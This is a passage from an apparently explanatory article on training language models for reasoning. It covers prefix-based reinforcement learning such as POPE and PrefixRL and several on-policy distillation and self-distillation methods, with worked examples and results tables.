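3. Add the prefix to the prompt, with an instruction to study the partial solution and complete it.
4. Run GRPO on equal numbers of prompts with and without prefixes, training only on the text that the model writes itself.

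*Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PrefixRL, which needs no human solutions. It samples from the starting model until it has one correct response to each problem. It then cuts that response at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, and trains on the original problem and three versions that each include the response up to one of those points. For a problem with a pass rate of one in 1,000, the search takes 1,000 rollouts on average, but PrefixRL runs it only once and reuses the result throughout training. If the model has no realistic chance of solving a problem, the solution has to come from elsewhere.

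### Why not train on the prefix?

Both groups tried imitation first. Qu and colleagues found that after SFT on the human solutions, the model recited them, and its outputs varied too little for reinforcement learning. When they stopped SFT early, the model wrote erratically, in a style that was neither its own nor the humans'. They also tried LUFFY with these solutions but could not get it to train stably, so there are no scores to compare.

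Demonstrations can cause problems even when their style is familiar to the model. In the PrefixRL experiments, the solutions came from the model itself, but SFT on them still caused a sharp loss of variety, probably because there was only one solution per problem to memorise. Importance-weighted training on the same solutions weighted some tokens as low as 0.001, and its gradients were noisy and suddenly spiked in size. PrefixRL's gradients were larger on average and less noisy than those from either importance-weighted training or ordinary reinforcement learning.

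These failures don't contradict the gains from HPT. HPT and LUFFY trained models to imitate tens of thousands of long solutions by a reasoning model, and those models had little prior training in that kind of reasoning. POPE started from a model that already reasoned well, and the human solutions to POPE's few hundred hard problems were much less like that model's own writing.

The table shows the POPE results. The hard problems are the ones in the training set, so only the last two columns measure performance on new problems. HMMT is usually considered a harder competition than AIME.

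| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| SFT on human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 24.5% |
| GRPO, hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| POPE, hard problems | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| GRPO, hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
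| POPE, hard and 1,000 easy problems | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

When the model trained only on hard problems, GRPO raised pass@1 to 13.6% without prefixes, which suggests that many of these problems were within reach despite 128 failed attempts. Prefixes mattered far more when training also included easy problems. Without them, GRPO concentrated on problems that were already earning rewards, an effect Qu and colleagues call ray interference, and pass@1 on the hard problems fell to 2.2%. With prefixes, the hard problems also earned rewards early on, and pass@1 stayed at 14.0%. Prefixes helped less on new problems, adding 3.4 points on HMMT and almost nothing on AIME. Bonuses for more random sampling and rewards based on pass@k did not make the hard problems more solvable.

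Setlur and colleagues report larger gains. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on long reasoning examples, then used 1,000 problems that it had failed to solve in 512 attempts. PrefixRL reached the same training accuracy as SFT followed by reinforcement learning with about half the compute, including the compute for finding the solutions. Its training accuracy then rose another 45 points. The reported AIME 2025 score rose from 38.2% to 61.3%. Prefixes from Qwen3-4B worked about as well for the Llama model as its own did.

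### From the prefix back to the whole problem

Success after a hint is useful only if the model can later solve the problem without one. In the example above, suppose that an unaided rollout reaches the end of the prefix with probability 0.005 and then finishes correctly with probability 0.2, which gives the pass rate of 0.001. If training with the prefix raises the second probability to 0.9, the unaided pass rate rises to 0.0045. Eight unaided rollouts then contain at least one pass 3.5% of the time instead of 0.8%. The model wrote the opening itself in those rollouts, so each pass reinforces the opening too. This is one reason to keep training on the original problems without the prefix as well.

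In the earlier task with six steps and ten options each, a model that starts from the first five steps of a correct demonstration needs about ten tries to find the last one. Once it has learned that step, it can start from four correct steps and again needs about ten tries, and so on back to the beginning. The total is about 60 tries instead of a million, the same saving as when a verifier marks every step. More generally, Setlur and colleagues construct best-case tasks where ordinary policy gradient needs exponentially many samples in the length of the response, and prove that training from prefixes needs only polynomially many.

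The PrefixRL paper also proves that adding prefixed problems doesn't change which policies are best, provided the prefixes come from correct solutions and some policy in the model family produces those solutions every time. These proofs concern an idealised algorithm. In practice, PrefixRL uses three cuts per problem, none near the start, so the model must still find the first 40% of a solution in some other way.

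Improvement from training on prefixed problems often carries over to problems without the prefix. When Setlur and colleagues trained only on prefixed problems, accuracy on the original problems also rose. In the example, if training had improved only what the model did after the prefix, the unaided pass rate could not have exceeded 0.5%, so a large gain would require a change in how the model begins its solutions.

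Qu and colleagues propose that this happens because reasoning models restate and re-examine earlier steps. A rollout that starts from a prefix often goes back over the beginning of the problem, and the model then learns from positions it could have reached unaided. To test this, they told the model to continue the partial solution without repeating or mentioning anything in it. The model did better on problems with prefixes but worse on problems without them, as their explanation predicts.

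The PrefixRL experiments suggest that the model does more than join a learned ending to an opening it rediscovers. On one hard problem, most of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and the model initially used it in close to 90% of its continuations. Training shifted the model away from the theorem and toward a different approach that had initially appeared in under 2% of continuations. The same shift appeared in its responses to the original problem, so the model was not just learning to reproduce the hint. This evidence comes from close study of only two problems.

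Transfer also has limits. When the prefixes were very long, accuracy on the original problems took many more training steps to improve. In another test, Qu and colleagues put a different problem and its full solution before the target problem. When the two problems shared a strategy, training raised pass@4 on the target problem to 63%, compared with 18% for ordinary reinforcement learning on that problem alone. An unrelated problem and solution made little difference. They add that a prefix may not be enough if the model lacks the knowledge to finish the solution, and that it might then have to train on the demonstration itself.

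## How can a pass-fail mark be turned into token-by-token guidance?

When a rollout on the sail problem goes wrong only at the cube root, GRPO penalises the correct algebra too. One remedy is to mark each step. Another is to compute a second set of token probabilities for the same rollout, using either a stronger model or the same model with extra information in its prompt. Comparing these with the original probabilities gives a number for each token, and the verifier's mark can control how training uses those numbers.

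### Matching a teacher on the model's own rollouts

On-policy distillation trains a model, called the student, to match a teacher's token probabilities on the student's own rollouts. It minimises

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t}\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. This is the reverse KL divergence, which is large when the student gives substantial probability to tokens that are very unlikely under the teacher. Comparing the whole vocabulary at every position takes a lot of memory, so trainers often compare only the student's most likely tokens, or only the token it sampled. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward*, describe the sampled-token version as the most widely used. It works like a policy gradient with a separate reward for each token,

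$$\log\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose the token that begins the faulty cube root has probability 0.6 under the student and 0.03 under the teacher. Its reward is about −3.0. A token in the correct algebra has probability 0.8 under the student and 0.9 under the teacher, so its reward is about +0.12. Most of the correction therefore falls on the mistake. The loss doesn't use the verifier, so it provides this signal even when all eight rollouts fail.

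For the same reason, the student inherits the teacher's errors. The loss can make a correct solution less likely if the teacher would have written it differently, and a mistake more likely if the teacher tends to make it too.

Even when a teacher's guidance is right for the teacher, copying it can lower a weaker student's pass rate. Suppose a problem has two solution methods. The student chooses method A 60% of the time and finishes it correctly half the time. It chooses method B 40% of the time but finishes it correctly only 10% of the time, so its pass rate is 34%. A stronger teacher, which can finish method B reliably, chooses it 90% of the time. If the student copies that choice but gets no better at finishing either method, its pass rate falls to 14%.

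*Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Su et al., 2026) proves a general version of this result. If the student tends to do worse after the tokens that the teacher favours, a small move towards the teacher at one position reduces both the KL divergence and the expected reward. The proof holds the rest of the student's behaviour fixed, but real distillation also trains the later steps, so the student may eventually learn to finish method B.

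### The same model with an error message

On-policy distillation needs a teacher that is better than the student, and the developer of a leading model may not have one. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the student itself, with feedback added to its prompt. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), works as follows:

1. Sample several rollouts on a question and run the checker on each.
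2. For each rollout, write a second prompt that contains the question and whatever feedback is available, such as an error message or a passing rollout on the same question.
3. Compute the model's token probabilities for the original rollout under this second prompt.
4. Train the model to give those probabilities under the original prompt, holding the feedback-informed probabilities fixed during the update.

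With $f$ for the feedback, the advantage of any possible next token $v$ is

$$A_t(v)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

In one example, Qwen3-8B wrote a Python function that returned the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback was that $n$ should not be included. Adding the feedback mainly changed the probabilities of the tokens that set the end of the range. Computing these probabilities takes much less time than writing a new response, because the model can process all the tokens of an existing response in parallel.

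SDPO can also work with only pass-fail marks by using a passing rollout as feedback for the failed ones. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on science questions and tool use with two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. After five hours of training, SDPO averaged about 70% and GRPO about 67%. Much of the difference came from chemistry, where Olmo3-7B-Instruct reached 80.0% with SDPO and 57.5% with the better of two GRPO versions. GRPO did better in biology with both models. On average, SDPO's responses were less than a third as long as GRPO's.

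If every rollout fails and the checker returns only a fail, the second prompt contains nothing new, and the model faces the same search problem as under GRPO. Error messages can help. On coding questions that the starting model rarely solved even in 64 attempts, training on each question's error messages took about a third as many attempts to find solutions as repeated sampling did.

The largest coding experiment used 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many rollouts. Training used half of each problem's tests and the final score used all of them, so the experiment measures how well the models learned these problems, not how well they would do on new ones.

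Both kinds of feedback contributed. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with the model's own passing rollouts alone, and 48.3% with both. Adding the failed attempt to the second prompt lowered the score to 44.5%, because it made the teacher more likely to repeat that attempt. The method still beat GRPO when every token in a response received the response's average advantage instead of its own, so some of the gain came from the content of the feedback and some from assigning it to particular tokens.

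Using the same model as student and teacher can be unstable. When the teacher copied the student's latest parameters, training eventually diverged, and accuracy never exceeded 36.1%. A slowly updated teacher reached 49.3%, and a teacher frozen at the starting model reached 48.8%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the teacher getting better during training.

The method also needs a model that can use feedback. SDPO did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B and only slightly better on the smallest Qwen3 models. Mixing the two methods' advantages, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's, helped the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the stronger ones.

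### Learning from written critiques

A critique can explain a mistake that no error message would catch. Song and colleagues use critiques only during training, so the model has to learn to do better on its first attempt. In their self-distillation method, the model answers a question, receives a critique and writes a second answer. Training then adjusts the probability of the second answer as a response to the original question, according to the verifier's mark. SDPO instead compares token probabilities on the first attempt, without generating a second.

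The choice of baseline affects whether successful corrections are reinforced. Suppose two of eight first attempts pass, and all eight second attempts pass after a critique. Subtracting the average mark of the second attempts would give each one an advantage of zero, even though the critiques worked. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average mark of the first attempts, which gives each corrected answer an advantage of 0.75.

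The other method trains the model to predict the critique, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. A critique of a failed response gives the model many tokens to learn from even when no rollout passes. The table shows first-attempt accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Knights and Knaves puzzles, the model has to work out who is lying. Both sets of mathematics results come from models trained on the DeepMath problems.

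| Task | Starting model | GRPO | Second answers | Critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 55.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

Critiques helped most on the puzzles, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems. When the researchers replaced each critique with a statement of only whether the answer was correct, self-distillation did much worse, so the benefit did not come only from having a second try.

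The critiques came from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, nearly thirty times the size of the student. Some of the gains therefore come from the larger model's knowledge, and the main comparison doesn't show whether distilling from that model directly would have worked better. Humans could write the critiques instead, but the experiments don't measure how good those critiques would need to be.

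### Moving towards a better teacher can lower the pass rate

Self-distillation assumes that feedback makes the model better. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, state the assumption as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T}[r(y)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)],$$

where $\pi_T$ is now the model with feedback. A trainer can test this by having the model answer with and without the feedback. In the LiveCodeBench experiment, Qwen3-8B scored 32.5% with error messages and 42.4% with its own passing solutions before any training, both above its unaided 27.9%. A misleading critique could break the assumption. Song and colleagues' second-answer method has some protection, because the verifier marks each revised answer before the model learns from it.

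Agrawal and colleagues prove that a better teacher does not guarantee improvement under reverse KL. Their counterexample, illustrated by the probabilities below, has three possible responses, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.

| Policy | Reward 1 | Reward 0.5 | Reward 0 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 5% | 50% | 45% | 0.300 |
| Teacher | 50% | 1% | 49% | 0.505 |
| Student after a small reverse-KL step | 7% | 40% | 53% | 0.271 |

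The teacher almost never gives the middling response, so reverse KL pushes the student strongly away from it. Most of the freed probability goes to the worst response, which the student already gives often. The decline in average reward would be temporary if the student could match the teacher completely, which would raise the average to 0.505. But in self-distillation the teacher may change before then, and a real model may be unable to match it.

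Their alternative, DistIL, adapts DAgger, an imitation-learning algorithm in which an expert labels the situations the learner gets into. At each position in the student's rollout, DistIL takes tokens from the teacher and raises their probability under the student. The loss is forward cross-entropy, as in SFT, but on text the student wrote. In the three-response example, an idealised step that moves each of the student's probabilities a tenth of the way to the teacher's raises the average reward to about 0.32. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, small steps of this kind improve the student whenever the teacher is better.

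They also object that SDPO assigns credit too locally. It corrects each token using the difference between the two distributions at that position, and ignores how an early token affects later differences. In a two-step task they construct, this local update leads to an average reward of 1/3, while an update that includes later differences leads to 2/5. DistIL passes later differences back to earlier tokens. On science questions with Qwen3-8B, it generally scored higher than SDPO and was more stable in long runs, although the two-step example doesn't show how much of that gain came from better credit assignment.

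### When the teacher and the verifier disagree

With an outside teacher, the trainer can use the verifier to filter out misleading corrections. Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation*, apply a filter to whole responses. They compare the teacher's log-probability for each rollout with the student's, and distil in only two cases:

- The response has a positive GRPO advantage, and the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does.
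- The response has a zero or negative advantage, and the teacher gives it a lower probability.

The filter excludes all other rollouts from the loss. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a 14-billion-parameter teacher and tested it on mathematics, coding and instruction following. With responses limited to about 1,000 tokens, the model averaged 46.9 with the filter, compared with 44.0 for ordinary distillation. With about 8,000 tokens, the averages were 53.7 and 50.9. On IFEval, the instruction-following test, the filtered model scored 48.6 at the shorter length, down from 52.1 before training.

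The filter is likely to keep failures more readily than passes, because the student wrote the rollouts and so, on average, gives them a higher log-probability than the teacher does. Also, if every rollout on a prompt passes, all the advantages are zero, and the filter treats these correct responses as failures. It then distils from the ones to which the teacher gives a lower log-probability than the student does.

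Lin and colleagues filter individual tokens instead. Their method, OPDVR, keeps the teacher's correction to a token only if it raises the token's probability in a passing response or lowers it in a failing one. With a 4-billion-parameter student, this dropped about half of the tokens from the update, yet the student averaged 49.1 on six mathematics tests, compared with 47.8 for ordinary distillation. Training on only the tokens that OPDVR drops gave 44.6, still above the student's starting score of 42.0. The corrections that conflict with the pass-fail mark are therefore less useful, but not all of them are harmful.

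Xu and colleagues keep all the corrections but give more weight to those that agree with the verifier, especially where the teacher and student differ most. They then rescale the weights to keep the total size of the corrections in each response the same. In separate single-run tests, assigning the pass-fail marks to the wrong responses lowered the score by 1.7 points, and reversing the rule lowered it by 3.8.

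### Adjusting how far to follow the teacher

Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation*, use the verifier to adjust the teacher's influence separately for each prompt. For every rollout, they compute how much more likely it is under the teacher than under the student's starting model $\pi_0$, on a log scale. They then calculate the correlation $c$ between these numbers and the pass-fail marks. The student learns to match a distribution proportional to

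$$\pi_T(v)^{1+\lambda c}\,\pi_0(v)^{-\lambda c},$$

with $\lambda=0.25$ in the main runs. Suppose four rollouts have log-ratios of 12, 8, 6 and 2, and only the first two pass. The correlation is 0.83, so the exponent on the teacher is 1.21 and the target goes beyond the teacher, further from the starting model. If only the last two pass, the correlation is −0.83 and the exponent is 0.79, which puts the target between the teacher and the starting model. At this setting, even complete disagreement only weakens the teacher's influence by a quarter.

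The table shows average scores on eight mathematics tests. The teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, scored 64.2.

| Training | 1.7-billion-parameter student | 4-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 50.9 | 64.7 |
| Distillation plus GRPO loss | 51.0 | 64.8 |
| Going beyond the teacher by a fixed amount | 52.3 | 65.3 |
| Using the correlation | 53.3 | 66.4 |

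Simply adding a GRPO loss made almost no difference. Much of the smaller student's improvement came from going beyond the teacher by a fixed amount, which doesn't require a verifier. The correlation is also undefined when all four rollouts in a group get the same mark, which happened in about 65% of groups. In those groups, the method goes beyond the teacher by the fixed amount, even if every rollout failed.

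Going beyond the teacher did not always help. Xu and colleagues compared several methods on seven mathematics tests, using a different set of starting models. They averaged results over three training runs for the 1.7-billion-parameter student, but used only one run per result for the 4-billion-parameter student.

| Training | 1.7-billion-parameter student | 4-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
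| Distillation | 42.7 | 48.4 |
| Distillation plus GRPO loss | 43.8 | 49.6 |
| Going beyond the teacher by a fixed amount | 41.1 | 49.9 |
| Token filter from Lin and colleagues | 45.0 | 49.8 |
| Reweighting by Xu and colleagues | 46.2 | 50.8 |

Here, going beyond the teacher made the smaller student worse, and adding GRPO improved both students' scores by more than a point. Using the verifier to select or reweight corrections beat ordinary distillation in all of these papers. The evidence for any particular rule is much weaker, because each group found that its own rule worked best, usually by about a point.

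Chen and Pang (2026), in *Residual Advantage*, reverse the roles by starting from the verifier's mark and using the teacher only to divide it among tokens. The advantage of token $t$ is

$$A_t=A^V+\lambda\,(g_t-\bar g).$$

$A^V$ is the usual advantage of the whole response, $g_t$ measures how much the teacher favours the token over the student's other options, and $\bar g$ is the average of $g_t$ over the response. The teacher's contributions therefore sum to zero over the response. For example, a failed 100-token response to the sail problem might have an advantage of −0.58. If the teacher's contribution is −1.8 for each of the ten cube-root tokens and +0.2 for each of the other 90, the cube-root tokens each get −2.38 and the others −0.38, so the average is still −0.58.

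With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, this raised GRPO's average score on three mathematics tests from 27.5% to 29.9% for a 1.7-billion-parameter student, and from 35.8% to 37.6% for a 4-billion-parameter student. Distillation alone gave 27.5% and 34.6%. Also training the teacher on the verifier's marks for the student's rollouts added about another percentage point.

### Spend the checked examples on the teacher

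All these methods take the teacher as given, but someone has to train it, and problems with reliable checks may be scarce. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, ask whether a small model benefits more from training on those problems directly or from learning from a larger model that has trained on them. They propose a sparse-to-dense principle, which is to use pass-fail rewards on the model best able to find good responses and then pass on what it learns through token probabilities. The procedure has three main stages and an optional fourth:

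1. Train the larger model with GRPO on the checked problems.
2. Have it write solutions, and train the small model to match its token probabilities on them.
3. Continue with on-policy distillation on the small model's own rollouts.
4. If some checked problems are left over, train the small model on them with GRPO.

The second stage prepares the small model for the third. Without it, the small model's rollouts may be so unlike the teacher's that a few very large corrections dominate each update. The main experiment used Qwen3-1.7B as the small model, Qwen3-8B as the teacher, and the same pool of checked problems for every method.

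| Training of the small model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO directly | 75.9% | 19.8% |
| Distillation from the teacher before its GRPO training | 71.5% | 15.0% |
| Distillation from the teacher after its GRPO training | 79.3% | 25.2% |
| The same, without stage 2 | 77.6% | 23.0% |
| The same, without stage 3 | 76.0% | 22.4% |

A larger teacher produced a worse student than direct GRPO did unless the teacher first had its own GRPO training. Similarly, with a 14-billion-parameter teacher, the student scored 72.8% on MATH500 before the teacher's GRPO training and 78.6% after. An 8-billion-parameter Llama student scored 55.4% with a 70-billion-parameter teacher that had no GRPO training, 59.8% with direct GRPO, and 62.1% with the GRPO-trained teacher. In coding, distillation from a trained teacher beat direct GRPO by 3.3 points on one test and 3.8 on another.

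GRPO on the small student model became more useful after distillation. When Sang and colleagues used half the problems for the first three stages, the student scored 75.4% on MATH500. GRPO on the other half raised its score to 78.5%, while further training on the problems already used raised it only to 75.7%. Using all the problems for the teacher instead gave 79.3%, but that 0.8-point advantage is about the size of the standard error, which doesn't include variation between training runs.

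The comparison uses the same number of checked problems for both methods, but not the same amount of compute. Training an 8-billion-parameter teacher with GRPO and then distilling it takes much more compute than training the small model directly, so the result applies most clearly when checked problems are scarcer than compute. A developer who needs several small models could reuse the same teacher for all of them, which would reduce the compute per model.

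The experiments cover only mathematics and coding, with students of up to 8 billion parameters. They don't show whether the advantage would persist for a 70-billion-parameter student with a larger teacher. Each student also had to use the same tokenizer (the rules that split text into tokens) as its teacher, which excludes many pairs of models. Sang and colleagues tested distillation and GRPO only as separate stages and make no claim about the best way to combine them. They also don't address what to do for the strongest model in a family, which has no larger model to learn from.
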